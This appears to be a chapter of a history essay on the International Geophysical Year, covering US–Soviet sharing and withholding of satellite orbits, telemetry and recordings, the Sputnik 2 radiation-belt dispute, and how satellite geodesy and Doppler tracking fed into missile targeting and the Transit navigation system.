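By then the evidence for a rapid buildup was weakening. Analysts counted 25 long-range test firings and described the program as orderly rather than a "crash" effort, according to the State Department's text of a *National Intelligence Estimate* from after November 1959. TerraDaily's *50th Aniversary Of The Russian ICBM Rocket 999* dates the R-7's formal entry into service to 20 January 1960. Wikipedia's *R-7 Semyorka* puts the number deployed at no more than six, with one launch pad at Baikonur and four at Plesetsk in northern Russia. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the American agencies cut their estimate of the whole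 Soviet intercontinental force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The analysts had overestimated the number of missiles but underestimated their size. In 1958 they thought the Soviet missile probably carried a warhead of about 2,000 pounds, although Sputnik 3 weighed more than 2,900. They doubted that it was designed to carry a 5,000-pound warhead because such a large missile would be very hard to supply and operate. The R-7 was even larger, and the difficulty of supplying and operating it helps explain why the Soviet Union deployed so few.

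## Sharing orbits while withholding telemetry and rocket data

A government could keep secret how many missiles it had built, but it could not hide the path of a satellite that transmitted while circling the Earth every hour and a half. The launching government also needed foreign help, because its own stations could receive the satellite's signals for only part of each orbit. IGY scientists shared orbits quickly and fairly freely, but they never agreed on who should have the recordings of a satellite's signals or whether the launching country had to explain what the signals meant.

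### Stations, cameras and volunteers

Minitrack's main stations formed a line along the east coast of North America and the west coast of South America. A satellite launched from Cape Canaveral would cross the line on every orbit, and John Mengel's tracking group expected to catch 90 percent of passes above 300 miles. But the stations were tuned to 108 megahertz, not the 20 and 40 megahertz that Sputnik 1 used.

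On the evening of 4 October 1957 Mengel's staff hurried to their control room at the Naval Research Laboratory, and most of them stayed for three days. The Army had not finished the network's communications, so the control room had direct lines only to Georgia and to Antofagasta in Chile. The staff reached the other stations by commercial cable, telephone and amateur radio, and sent special receivers by air. Station crews improvised antennas for 40 megahertz. The crew at Lima, Peru, mounted two above the regular antennas on lengths of two-by-four and first tracked Sputnik on 11 October. Before a later pass, someone had to hold in a safety switch with a screwdriver because it kept cutting out. Homer Newell had told the Washington conference that a conversion would take several months, but according to NASA, five stations achieved limited tracking in about two weeks.

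Until then the Americans relied heavily on amateurs. On the first night the US National Committee appealed to the American Radio Relay League, which had 70,000 members, many with short-wave sets that could receive the signal. By eight the next morning, Richard Porter, Lloyd Berkner and others had used their reports to work out a rough orbit and had told the press where the satellite was. The Soviet Union depended on amateurs too. Radio club members at Khabarovsk and Magadan, in the Soviet Far East, supplied some of the earliest evidence that Sputnik had reached orbit, as Bulkeley recounts in *Sputniks*.

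The Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the optical tracking. Its Moonwatch program organized volunteers with binoculars and small telescopes, eventually about 8,000 people in 250 teams. Teams in Sydney and Woomera, Australia, made the first confirmed sightings on 8 October. Observers reported about 363 sightings during Sputnik 1's three months in orbit, but Fred Whipple, the observatory's director, concluded that they had all seen the spent rocket stage trailing the satellite. He supposed that Soviet engineers had painted the satellite black, but the Soviet delegate Anatoly Blagonravov had told the Washington conference on 5 October that its surface was polished to make it easier to see.

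The observatory planned twelve Baker-Nunn cameras to determine satellites' positions precisely. These large telescopic instruments photographed a satellite against the stars. Only one existed on 4 October, and it was in pieces at a California factory. The builders reassembled it in time to photograph the rocket stage on 17 October, but the full network was not working until June 1958.

Military organizations ran much of the American radio network. The Army did most of the construction and ran the stations in Latin America and Georgia, a Navy laboratory ran the one in San Diego, and Australia's Weapons Research Establishment ran the one at Woomera. An institute of the Soviet Ministry of Defense had drawn up the plans for the Soviet ground control system.

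The American armed services also wanted the observations, because they needed to know which foreign satellites were overhead. Soon after Sputnik, the Air Force set up Project Space Track near Boston to compute orbits from the reports of civilian and military observers, so a volunteer's sighting for the IGY could contribute to a military catalog of satellites. In 1958 the Naval Research Laboratory began adapting Minitrack's methods for a line of stations across the southern United States. These stations could find a satellite that did not transmit by detecting radio waves reflected from it.

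### The rules of October 1957

*The Origins and Principles of the World Data Center System* (Korsmo, 2010) uses archives to show that the centers were to be open to any researcher, but that their planners also wanted to protect each investigator's right to publish. The American center's planners considered monthly or quarterly exchanges realistic for IGY data in general. The US National Committee had been more ambitious about satellites, promising participating countries in August 1955 "complete information about the orbiting vehicle and its instrumentation" so that they could observe and use the satellite.

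The Washington conference had to turn such promises into rules that the Soviet delegation would accept. Walsh, who found the minutes in James Van Allen's papers, describes how a working group on rockets started from a two-page American form. Whoever launched a rocket would report:

- what kind of rocket it was, and when and where it flew;
- the purpose of the flight and preliminary information about it;
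- the equipment on board and the ground equipment for tracking and telemetry;
- preliminary results.

According to the minutes, the group first deleted "non-essential portions". Walsh does not identify them, so it is unclear whether they included anything of military interest. Within two weeks of each firing, launching groups were to send the completed form to every country in the IGY rocket program and to the World Data Centers in Washington and Moscow.

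The Soviet delegate, A. M. Kasatkin, accepted the shortened form "in principle" but asked for 24 hours to study it. On 3 October he said that the Soviet Union would comply fully for meteorological rockets, but for geophysical rockets it would describe only the experiments and their containers. Other scientists could still learn from the form what the Soviet Union had measured, but not what kind of rocket had carried the instruments.

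Walsh takes this to mean that Soviet satellite data would be limited too. That is his inference, because the form covered rocket firings, which had a separate working group from satellites. Soviet practice with satellites was similar, though. Two days later Blagonravov described Sputnik's shape, antennas and transmitter to the conference, but the rocket remained secret.

The rocket group left the release of raw data "to the discretion of the launching group" and the publication of finished results to the scientific journals. Scientists had an ordinary reason to want this rule, since researchers who build an instrument expect to analyze its readings first. But the rule set no deadline and did not require a reason, so a government could withhold readings for military purposes without breaking it. Kasatkin was also vague about visits to launch sites. He thought a visit to the site in Franz Josef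 Land, in the Arctic, could "probably" be arranged, but had no information about the others.

Sharing orbital data caused much less trouble, and neither government gave up much by agreeing to it. The working group on satellite launching and tracking unanimously recommended that both countries rapidly distribute first single observations, then orbital elements once these had been calculated. The United States would send its data to the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Union would send its data to the Smithsonian observatory, both using an international communications network.

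The delegates made less progress on telemetry. W. T. Blackband, a British delegate, pointed out that a Soviet satellite would pass over Britain and asked both countries for the details a listener would need: the number of channels, the characteristics of each, what each measured, and how to convert the recorded signal into a value. The Soviet delegation gave only the two transmission frequencies. It added that the frequencies of later satellites would depend on how well the first ones worked and on the conference's recommendations, for which it wanted "detailed and specific reasons".

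### Two programs, one guide

The rules did not settle whether scientists who recorded another country's satellite should send the original recording to that country's IGY committee and, if so, how soon. The launching country knew the code but did not have the recording, which the listeners could not decode.

In January 1958 Archibald Day, CSAGI's British coordinator, went to Moscow to settle this and other questions for his guide to the World Data Centers. By then the Soviet Union had launched two satellites and the United States none. Soviet officials presented revisions and discussed them constructively. They later sent another version, saying that it was what "we shall stick to". Day accepted what he called "the two programme principle", which Bulkeley translates as an agreement to differ. He was still proposing more discussion and amendments in April, when he was trying to finish the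 guide.

A working group tried again at CSAGI's assembly in Moscow that summer. Newell, its acting chairman, told the closing session that the existing agreements were "too general to be workable" and that his group had failed to agree on anything more detailed. William Kellogg of the Rand Corporation, who reported this, still thought working arrangements were inevitable because satellites crossed every border and sent their signals everywhere. The final text came out in 1959, after the IGY had ended, and left the question of the recordings unresolved.

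*The Electronic Geophysical Year (eGY) and the World Data Center System* (Clark, Minster and Kihn, 2008) reports that CSAGI set up a system of 27 World Data Centers to serve the IGY, and that the IGY's data survive there. Walsh therefore goes too far when he says that the centers did not materialize during the Year. His complaint is fairer for satellites alone, because the two countries that launched them had not agreed on what to put in the centers.

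### The Sputnik 2 recordings

The most famous consequence of this disagreement was supposedly that Soviet scientists failed to discover the radiation belts around the Earth. Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November 1957, carried two Geiger counters to measure cosmic rays. Its altitude ranged from 225 to about 1,670 kilometers, high enough to reach the belts, which Van Allen's group found with Explorer 1 and Explorer 3 the following year. But Sergei Vernov and Aleksandr Chudakov, two of the physicists responsible for the counters, had data only from above Soviet territory, where the satellite was between 225 and 700 kilometers up (Vernov and Chudakov (1960), in *Investigations of Cosmic Radiation and of the Terrestrial Corpuscular Radiation*).

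The satellite's orbit was highest over the southern hemisphere. Australian scientists recorded its signals and asked for the code, but Soviet officials refused to provide it. The Soviet side then demanded the recordings, and the Australians refused. Baker and Panasyuk (2017), in *Discovering Earth's radiation belts*, conclude that secrecy "stymied" Soviet science. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center gives much the same account and adds that the Soviet Union did not track the satellite over Australia. The transmitters worked for only about a week, so nobody could collect the missing readings later.

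An early press account, Time's *Reach into Space*, reported a theory that the Russians had "outsmarted themselves" by refusing to explain their signals. Another theory it offered was that radiation had overwhelmed the Geiger tubes near the top of the orbit and Soviet scientists had not known how to interpret the result. The second theory was plausible because the same thing happened to the Americans. Explorer 1's counter sometimes fell to zero, which puzzled Van Allen's group until one of his students realized that too much radiation could cause a zero reading.

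On 7 November, both of the Vernov group's counters showed an increase of more than 50 percent over the far north of Soviet territory, while cosmic radiation stayed constant. Baker and Panasyuk say that the scientists knew of a small solar flare and took the increase for particles from the Sun. The counters had actually detected the edge of what became known as the outer radiation belt. Readings from greater heights might have corrected the mistake.

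It is also uncertain how much the Australian tapes contained. Vernov and Chudakov later used Sputnik 3 to study the radiation belts. They found that the inner belt, which Van Allen's satellites had discovered, came down to about 600 kilometers over South America but stayed above 1,600 kilometers over Australia. Sputnik 2 climbed only slightly higher than 1,600 kilometers, so it may have barely reached the inner belt over Australia, though it could have entered the outer belt on its more southerly passes.

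Van Allen denied that his group owed its priority to better access to foreign stations. Bulkeley reports this as a "carefully stated opinion", and Van Allen had an obvious interest in the matter. He told Walsh more casually that "the rascals did themselves in with scarce data". Vernov and Chudakov did not dispute that Van Allen had obtained the first data on intense radiation near the equator, but they claimed that the outer belt had been discovered with Sputniks 2 and 3.

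In a second version of the story, a failed tape recorder kept Vernov from discovering the belts first. Sputnik 3 carried the recorder to store readings between ground stations, but according to Orbital Focus it failed immediately, and the satellite could then send data only while in range of a station. Walsh, citing Harford, suggests that without this failure Vernov might have discovered the belts months before Van Allen, but Van Allen announced his discovery on 1 May 1958, and Sputnik 3 did not reach orbit until 15 May. Even if the launch attempt on 27 April had succeeded, Vernov would have had a lead of only a few days.

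The broken recorder made the belts harder to map, but Vernov's group found several ways around it. Scientists aboard the ship *Ob* recorded Sputnik 3's signals near South America, and members of the Soviet Antarctic expedition did so farther south. The group could also use the satellite's detector, whose sodium iodide crystal kept glowing faintly after radiation in the inner belt struck it. Twenty to fifty minutes later, when the satellite was over the Soviet Union, the glow was still strong enough to measure, so they could estimate how much radiation the crystal had received. Most of the glow had faded by the next orbit.

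In a footnote, Vernov and Chudakov thank people in the United States, Britain and Australia for sending recordings of Sputnik 3 to Moscow, and call the recordings "of great interest". The American senders included Porter and Hugh Odishaw, the executive secretary of the US National Committee. The refusal to share tapes during the standoff over Sputnik 2 therefore did not last, and Australians were among those who later sent recordings of Sputnik 3. Vernov and Chudakov do not say whether anyone got the code in return.

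Soviet scientists probably lost a chance to recognize the belts before the Americans did because the Soviet Union withheld the code. It is much less certain that they would have succeeded, since they would have needed the right tapes soon enough, counters that still gave intelligible readings, and a better interpretation than the one they had given their own data.

Soviet officials' reasons for guarding the code so closely can only be inferred. Yuri Galperin, who worked on an experiment for Sputnik 3, told Walsh that censors watched anything connected with rockets, satellites and classified industries, but that physicists could freely publish physical results that didn't touch on weapons. Telemetry belonged to both categories, because the same kind of radio link carried Geiger counts from satellites and performance data from missiles. Sputnik 2 even stayed attached to the last stage of its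 rocket. Officials may have feared that explaining the scientific channels would help foreigners read others.

### A telegram and a list of instruments

On 18 May 1960, more than a year after the IGY ended, Van Allen sent Leonid Sedov a telegram asking for the telemetry code of a new Soviet satellite and offering to send his own magnetic tape recording to Moscow. The Australians had failed to arrange the same kind of exchange two and a half years earlier. There was still no procedure for it, so Van Allen had to ask a Soviet scientist he knew personally. Walsh records no reply. Soviet colleagues usually did not answer letters, although they told Van Allen when he met them later that they had received them. He thought censors would not let them write back.

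The Washington conference had also called the exchange of scientific instruments "highly desirable" and asked the two national committees for proposals. In January 1958, ten days before the launch of Explorer 1, an IGY working group had a list, which included no rocket that could launch a satellite. The United States would supply an Aerobee research rocket, a mass spectrometer, magnetometers, solar power supplies, and satellite data links that included a telemetry system and a counter from Van Allen's laboratory. The Soviet Union would supply a meteorological rocket, magnetometers, solar power supplies, spectrographs and an instrument for observing the Sun's corona in X-rays.

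Herbert Friedman of the Naval Research Laboratory, who chaired the committee on the exchange, sent the list to Odishaw on 3 February and asked him to obtain the American government's approval. Friedman suggested making the exchange at the Moscow assembly in August. Soviet delegates had shown definite interest in the American items. Van Allen said in 2000 that, as far as he knew, no exchange ever took place. Walsh does not say whether either government refused, but the scientists could not make the exchange on their own authority.

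Friedman had already brought home some Soviet equipment without anyone's approval. In November 1957, while he was in Leningrad for a conference, his hosts took him to see a cutaway replica of Sputnik 2 at a trade fair. He noted the serial numbers on its Geiger tubes. The next day he saw an identical tube in the window of a shop that sold laboratory equipment to schools and bought two for a ruble. When he got back, a naval intelligence agent told him that the CIA had learned nothing about Sputnik 2's instruments, and borrowed the tubes.

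Soviet officials had reason to suspect that scientific contacts would help American intelligence. Before Van Allen went to Moscow in 1959, a man he presumed was from the CIA asked him to find out who worked in the Soviet space program and where the launch sites were. One of the agency's written questions after the trip was whether his hosts had been evasive or secretive. He reported to three agents in a Washington hotel room while they played music on the radio. He told Walsh that he was happy to help but "never knew anything worth mentioning".

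### What each side supplied

Both countries shared finished results most freely. The Moscow assembly of 1958 heard 77 papers, and Ernest Ray, from Van Allen's laboratory, presented the first findings of Explorers 1 and 3. Van Allen published in the British journal *Nature* because it was quick, and he did not recall having to submit the article for security review. At the Moscow conference in 1959, he expected Soviet scientists to be secretive but "couldn't get them to stop talking". The detail in a *Pravda* article on Sputnik 3 also amazed him.

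He told Walsh that the Soviet scientists "were as open as we were". This was true of their conclusions, but he also complained that the exact figures he needed to assess the work came slowly. Soviet papers from 1958 and 1959 did not reach his group in translation until 1960. Language and publishing caused more of the delay than secrecy did, but the delay still kept both sides from readily checking each other's results during the Year.

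| Item | From the United States | From the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission frequencies | Announced in 1956 | Published in the summer of 1957 |
| Orbits | Predictions from Minitrack and the Smithsonian | Orbits and viewing times in Pravda |
| Satellite and experiments | Described before launch | Outlined before launch, described more fully afterward |
| Telemetry | System offered for exchange but not sent | Code refused to the Australians; no recorded reply to Van Allen |
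| Recordings of the other country's satellites | Sputnik 3 recordings sent to Moscow | None reported |
| Finished results | Conference papers and journals | Conference papers, journals and Pravda |
| Launch vehicle | Most details classified | Design secret |
| Instruments | None | None, apart from Friedman's two Geiger tubes |

The exchange of recordings was one-sided partly because of geography. The Soviet committee needed tapes from foreign stations, especially in the southern hemisphere. American satellites did not cross the Soviet Union, and the United States had arranged for stations abroad to receive their signals, so Soviet scientists had few recordings that the Americans needed. The telemetry code was the most useful thing they could have offered in return.

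## Measuring the Earth's shape and aiming missiles

The orbital data that both countries shared readily had a military use. Irregularities in the Earth's gravity change a satellite's orbit slightly from day to day, and anyone who tracks the satellite long enough can calculate the Earth's shape from those changes. That knowledge helps to aim missiles, and NSC 5520 had listed it in 1955 among the benefits of a satellite.

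### Why a missile needs geodesy

A missile can perform perfectly and still miss if its crew has the wrong position for the target. Positions come from geodesy, which surveyors had traditionally practiced one country at a time. They started from a chosen point, measured outward in a network of triangles, and calculated latitudes and longitudes on an ellipsoid, a slightly flattened sphere whose dimensions suited their region. The starting point and the ellipsoid make up a datum. The American datum started from a ranch in Kansas, and the Soviet one from the Pulkovo observatory near Leningrad. Positions on different datums do not match. The CIA's *A Summary of Estimated Soviet Capabilities in Geodesy, Gravimetry, and Cartography* (1957) noted that adjoining countries had placed the same point hundreds of meters and sometimes several kilometers apart.

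Neighboring countries can settle such a disagreement by surveying across their border, but a chain of survey triangles stops at the coast. A missile crew could know the position of its launch site accurately on one datum and the position of a target across the ocean accurately on another, and still not know the distance or direction between them. John Cloud (2000), in *Crossing the Olentangy River*, a history of the geodesists at Ohio State University, complains that historians of missile accuracy have studied guidance instruments closely but largely ignored this half of the problem.

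Uneven gravity also causes errors, because surveyors measure angles from the vertical, which they find with a plumb line or a level. A mountain range or a mass of dense rock pulls the line slightly away from the perpendicular to the ellipsoid, by an angle that geodesists call the deflection of the vertical. If the figure for this angle is wrong by one second of arc, a position worked out from the stars is wrong by about 100 feet. Crews also level a missile's guidance system by local gravity, so the same error tilts its reference for the whole flight.

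Once the missile is in the air, uneven gravity bends its path. The CIA warned that over a long range this could cause an even larger error than a misplaced target. Its analysts thought measuring the deflection at launch sites was most urgent, followed by measuring gravity along the likely flight paths.

### How much geodesy added to the miss

Several methods could extend a survey across water. During the solar eclipse of May 1948, Ohio State teams at widely separated stations timed the beginning and end of totality to calculate the distances between them. An Air Force laboratory wrote that a measurement from Asia to the Aleutian Islands would be "most useful in the firing of long range guided missiles". The Air Force also used HIRAN, an electronic system that directly measured the sides of very large triangles, to extend surveys from continent to island to continent.

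The CIA's *Basic Elements of the Geodetic Problem*, written around 1960, puts the uncertainty of the HIRAN link between Europe and North America at 240 feet either way. It gives an uncertainty of 500 feet for the distance from Cape Canaveral to Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, which American geodesists had worked out from gravity measurements. In March 1955 the rocket panel of the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year hoped to use satellites to measure intercontinental distances more accurately, to about 100 feet, if observers could time a satellite to a hundredth of a second.

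A missile's accuracy is usually given as its circular error probable, the radius within which half the shots should land. An article in the Air Force's secret *Air Intelligence Digest*, which survives in the CIA's *Geodetic Control Gains Importance as Missile Accuracy Is Increased* (1959), explained how to include the geodetic error. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two errors' squares, so it depends mostly on the larger one.

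| Missile's own error (feet) | Geodetic error (feet) | Combined error (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,050 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,100 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,070 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,410 |

In April 1957 the CIA estimated that missiles' own errors were at least ten times as large as the geodetic errors. At that ratio, geodetic errors add only half a percent to the miss. The agency also assumed a warhead that could destroy everything within four or five miles, which made an error of a few hundred feet even less important. Its analysts still took geodesy seriously, because missiles would improve, some targets would not justify a large warhead, and surveying a large area could take years.

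According to the Air Force article, American geodesists had only poor positions for about 20 percent of the targets in the Soviet Bloc, including many important ones. These positions were wrong by more than 2,000 feet or by an unknown amount. Underground missile sites were the hardest case because a warhead had to land close to them.

The square-root formula also understates the harm from geodetic error. The CIA's *Probable United States and USSR Geodetic Accuracies Between ICBM Launch Sites* (1957) distinguishes the random errors of a missile from the systematic errors of geodesy. Random errors scatter missiles around the aiming point, so a second or third shot may hit. An error in the target's position moves the aiming point for every missile. The government has withheld the next eleven pages from the released copy.

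### How an orbit measures the Earth

If the Earth were a uniform sphere, a satellite's orbit would stay in a plane that always faced the same way among the stars. The real Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge pulls the satellite toward the equatorial plane. Because the satellite is moving, this pull does not tip the orbit into that plane. It swings the orbit around the Earth's axis, much as gravity makes a leaning top swing around instead of falling over. For a satellite launched toward the east, the points where it crosses the equator drift westward at a rate of

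dΩ/dt = −(3/2) J₂ n (R/p)² cos i

- Ω is the direction, measured against the stars, of the point where the satellite crosses the equator going north, and dΩ/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- J₂ expresses the size of the equatorial bulge's effect on gravity, about 0.0010826.
- n is the satellite's average angular speed around the Earth.
- R is the Earth's radius at the equator, 6,378 kilometers.
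- p describes the size and shape of the orbit. It equals a(1 − e²), where a is the average of the satellite's greatest and least distances from the Earth's center and e is the eccentricity, which is zero for a circle.
- i is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator.

Vanguard 1, which the Navy launched on 17 March 1958, ranged from about 654 to 3,969 kilometers above the ground, at an inclination of 34.25 degrees. Its average distance from the Earth's center was therefore 8,690 kilometers, its eccentricity 0.191 and p about 8,373 kilometers. It took 134 minutes to go around, so n was 3,858 degrees a day. With (R/p)² equal to 0.580 and cos i to 0.827, the formula gives

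dΩ/dt = −1.5 × 0.0010826 × 3,858 × 0.580 × 0.827 ≈ −3.0 degrees a day.

Geodesists observed the rate and the orbit, then solved the formula for J₂. From J₂ they could calculate the flattening f, the fraction by which the Earth's polar radius is shorter than its equatorial radius, using f ≈ (3J₂ + m)/2, where m, about 0.00346, is the ratio of centrifugal acceleration to gravity at the equator. This gives a flattening of about 1/298.

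The method is sensitive because the drift accumulates. If the flattening were 1/297 instead of 1/298.3, Vanguard 1's orbit would turn 0.027 degrees a day faster, and after 100 days the difference would be almost 3 degrees. So observers did not need the satellite's exact position on any one night, which they would have needed to measure the distance between two continents.

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Geodesy Through 1967* (1957), completed two weeks after Sputnik 1, predicted that the study of satellite orbits would yield results only eventually. It judged that this would require a satellite in a nearly circular orbit, preferably several thousand miles up, and accurate observations from all over the Earth. Sputnik 2's orbit was good enough to yield results even though it was low and elongated.

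### A smaller bulge and a slight pear shape

Before satellites, Western geodesists commonly used a flattening of 1/297. In 1958 Robert Merson and Desmond King-Hele, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, calculated about 1/298.1 from the orbit of Sputnik 2. Vanguard 1 was better for this measurement because it stayed high enough to avoid most air drag and its solar cells powered a transmitter for years. Its orbit led to a value of 1/298.3. The change from 1/297 to 1/298.3 reduces the difference between the equatorial and polar radii from 21.48 to 21.38 kilometers.

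Soviet geodesists had less to correct because the ellipsoid that Feodosy Krasovskiy's group completed in 1940 already had a flattening of 1/298.3. The US Army Map Service had told the CIA that its own new ellipsoid was superior, but satellite data fit Krasovskiy's better, at least on the flattening.

Vanguard 1's orbit also showed that the northern and southern hemispheres pull differently, which the formula for the bulge leaves out. In the summer of 1958 Ann Eckels, who worked with John O'Keefe, noticed slight variations in the orbit, according to Time's *Earth's Bulges*. The orbit's lowest point moves around the Earth and returns to the same place relative to the equator about every 82 days, and over that period its height rose and fell by a few kilometers. A bulge that is symmetrical about the equator could not cause this.

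O'Keefe, Eckels and R. K. Squires published the explanation in 1959, and NASA later catalogued the work as *Vanguard measurements give pear-shaped component of earth's figure* (Eckels, O'Keefe and Squires, 1966). They had found the third zonal harmonic, a component of gravity that varies with latitude and has opposite signs in the two hemispheres. It raises sea level by about 15 meters at the North Pole and lowers it by about 15 meters at the South Pole. The term "pear-shaped" exaggerates this effect, since the Earth's equatorial bulge is more than a thousand times as large.

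The finding was small, but it mattered to geophysics because it challenged isostasy, the hypothesis that the weight of rock above a certain depth is the same everywhere because the crust floats in balance. Geodesists had relied on this hypothesis, but Vanguard 1's orbit indicated that the Earth's interior was strong enough to support large departures from this balance. Cloud writes of "the fall of isostasy", but O'Keefe's 1978 judgment was narrower. He thought that isostasy was not true on a large scale, "at least not to the extent demanded" by geodesists' basic hypothesis. The finding damaged the plans of Weikko Heiskanen, the Finnish geodesist who directed the work at Ohio State, because he had based his method for mapping the world's gravity on isostasy.

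### From Sputnik's signal to Transit

The most useful military result came from two physicists outside the IGY's tracking program. William Guier and George Weiffenbach worked at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which developed missiles for the Navy. In *Genesis of Satellite Navigation*, they recall discussing Sputnik 1 over lunch on the Monday after the launch and being surprised that nobody at the laboratory had tried to pick up its signal. Weiffenbach had a 20-megahertz receiver for his doctoral research, and Guier brought in his new tape recorder.

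Sputnik's transmitter was about 1,000 hertz off 20 megahertz, so their receiver produced an audible tone. The tone fell from about 1,500 hertz to about 500 as the satellite passed because of the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren drop in pitch as it goes by. The satellite's motion raised the frequency by about 500 hertz as it approached and lowered it by about 500 as it receded. Dividing 500 hertz by 20 megahertz and multiplying by the speed of light gives 7.5 kilometers per second, roughly the speed of a satellite in a low orbit.

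How quickly the tone fell gave the satellite's distance, because a near satellite changes direction relative to the listener more abruptly than a distant one. *Navigation at APL* (2010) explains that, for an object moving in a straight line, the frequency curve gives the speed and the time and distance of closest approach. At closest approach, the frequency falls at a rate of fv²/(cd), where f is the transmitted frequency, v the speed, c the speed of light and d the distance. At 7.5 kilometers per second and a distance of 500 kilometers, the tone drops by 7.5 hertz every second. The laboratory already used this method to estimate how close a guided missile had come to its target.

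Over the following months Guier and Weiffenbach replaced the straight line with a full orbit and used a computer to find the one that best fitted the whole curve. The fit had nine unknowns, made up of six numbers for the orbit and three corrections for the satellite's frequency, the drift in that frequency and the bending of the signal in the ionosphere. To general surprise, one pass from horizon to horizon gave a useful answer. The organizations officially responsible for tracking satellites measured angles, but Guier and Weiffenbach had only Doppler data, and they later thought this was lucky.

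On 17 March 1958, the day Vanguard 1 went into orbit, their superior Frank McClure called them in and asked them to close the door. He asked whether they could reverse the problem and find the listener's position from a known orbit. This was easier, because two unknowns, the listener's latitude and longitude, replaced the six that described the orbit. If the satellite also transmitted on two very stable frequencies, they could eliminate the ionosphere and the drift, leaving three unknowns. Their first simulations gave what they called "unbelievable accuracy".

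McClure knew that the Navy needed a way to find a submarine's position. It was building submarines to launch Polaris, a ballistic missile, and wanted to know their position to within a few hundred feet, because an error there would become an error at the target. Sonar could compare the seabed with a chart, but the sound would give the submarine away. Another plan was to track satellites with a three-foot dish, but radar could detect the dish. A Doppler receiver needed only a simple antenna and did not have to transmit. Over one weekend McClure and Richard Kershner sketched the system that became Transit. Ground stations would track several satellites in polar orbits and send each one its predicted orbit, which the satellite would broadcast to the submarines. Kershner says in *Navigation Satellites* that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for Transit at first.

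Guier and Weiffenbach (1960) made the principle public in an engineering journal that April. Their paper, *A Satellite Doppler Navigation System*, reported that one satellite pass could fix a position to within half a mile. The Navy wanted much greater accuracy. To predict an orbit accurately, the laboratory needed better knowledge of gravity and of its own stations' coordinates, and, according to *The Transit Satellite Geodesy Program*, it had to improve both together. Guier and Weiffenbach had not expected the Earth's gravity field to be so complicated. Penn State's *Satellite Positioning* notes that the government classified the system in 1964 and declassified it in 1967, after which civilians used it widely.

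### Secret gravity and secret coordinates

Scientists published the flattening, the pear-shaped term and the Doppler method. Governments were much less willing to release gravity measurements made on the ground, although gravity was one of the IGY's subjects. The Soviet Union had begun a systematic survey in 1932, with at least one measurement for every 1,000 square kilometers. By 1947 it had 15,000 measurements, and prospectors for oil and minerals later added "hundreds of thousands", by one authority's estimate. In 1957 the CIA's newest Soviet catalog was an unofficial compilation from 1935 with 6,000 points. Soviet geodesists had meanwhile been collecting the measurements that other countries published, and had more than 25,000 by 1951.

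The IGY hardly changed this. Within the Soviet Union, the gravity program for the Year consisted of two stations that recorded the slight variations caused by tides, and the CIA considered these data militarily worthless. When Americans asked why a release of Arctic data did not include gravity, the Soviets answered that gravity data were still strategic and that the US Air Force was known to be interested in them. At an IGY meeting in 1956, Soviet delegates pointed out that the United States had not published its submarine gravity readings either. American oil companies also kept their gravity data as commercial secrets.

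The Soviet side was right about the Air Force. In 1951 Heiskanen's group at Ohio State proposed collecting gravity data worldwide. The Air Force agreed to pay, but wanted a classified contract that concentrated on Eurasia east of a line from Leningrad through Moscow to Stalingrad. Paul Pepper, who coordinated the research, replied that the project needed the help of many foreign scientists and could not get it if the contract was highly classified. He suggested leaving the line and Eurasia out of the contract. The March 1953 version instead covered data on "areas designated by the Contracting Officer".

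This correspondence, which Cloud found in the university's archives, shows a cover story being developed. The worldwide gravity survey was real science that Heiskanen wanted for its own sake. But foreign geodesists who contributed measurements could not have learned from the contract that the sponsor's priority was the deflection of the vertical in the Soviet interior.

Gravity data alone could not locate a particular airfield or missile site, so the United States also used secret photographs and captured German archives, which included surveys of Soviet territory. The CIA's April 1958 memorandum *A Method for the Determination of Relative Coordinates for Missile Target Location* records that the Air Force had earlier seen no need to use U-2 flights for geodesy but had recently changed its mind.

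The American services combined their results in the World Geodetic System 1960, a single datum for launch sites and targets on every continent. It used surface gravity, star observations and HIRAN distances. Satellites contributed only the value for the Earth's flattening, an openly published result that went directly into a military system. Invention & Technology's *Irene K. Fischer, Geodesist* describes Fischer, a mathematician at the Army Map Service, as central to the system's development and adds that much of her work was classified at the time.

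Satellite geodesy became harder to keep open. The Army, Navy, Air Force and NASA shared ANNA, a 1962 satellite that carried a flashing light. According to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a camera's unknown position could be calculated from its photographs of the flashes against the stars. This would be equally useful to mapmakers and missile planners. NASA and the Defense Department could not agree on who should see the data. NASA eventually published its results, while the department decided alone what to do with its own. Homer Newell, by then a senior NASA scientist, compared the arrangement to apartheid.

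### What the missiles gained

The published satellite results made very little difference to the missiles of 1957–60. The new flattening moved the calculated position of the poles by about 300 feet relative to the equator and slightly changed the calculated pull on a missile in flight. Even if the old value had caused an error of 1,000 feet, which is a generous assumption, correcting it would have reduced the total error of a missile with 5,000 feet of error from other sources by only 2 percent. The reduction would have been almost a third for a missile with 1,000 feet of other error, but such missiles did not yet exist. The 1959 article called an error that small "a tremendous achievement". The pear-shaped term, about 50 feet at each pole, mattered even less than the flattening.

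Cloud credits the geodesists with an Earth model that made accurate ICBM targeting possible. This claim is more convincing for the World Geodetic System of 1972, which drew heavily on satellite tracking, than for the system of 1960.

The Soviet Union gained more from ordinary Western openness than from satellites. Nearly every country outside the Soviet Bloc published maps and survey catalogs, which the CIA counted among Soviet advantages. With these and a survey link across the Bering Strait, the CIA thought, Soviet geodesists could locate American targets to within 300 to 500 feet, or to no better than 1,000 feet in less favorable conditions. It also expected them to depend on foreign observations, chiefly from the American network, for any satellite geodesy. The IGY's rules on sharing orbits gave them such observations, but the main result confirmed the value for the Earth's flattening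 that they had been using since the 1940s.

The United States had more to learn, because the Soviet Union published little about its own territory. Tracking a satellite's orbit could improve the geodetic datum but not show where a Soviet missile site was. That information came from espionage and photography.

The real military gain was satellite navigation, which the United States developed first, as Transit, after Guier and Weiffenbach tracked a Soviet satellite. Soviet officials could hardly have prevented this by keeping their telemetry code secret, because the two men used only the changing frequency of a signal that the whole world had been invited to hear. Soviet engineers later built navigation satellites on the same principle. Transit also came too late for the first Polaris patrols, which began more than three years before the Navy put the system into regular service in 1964.

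## The radiation belts and the secret Argus explosions

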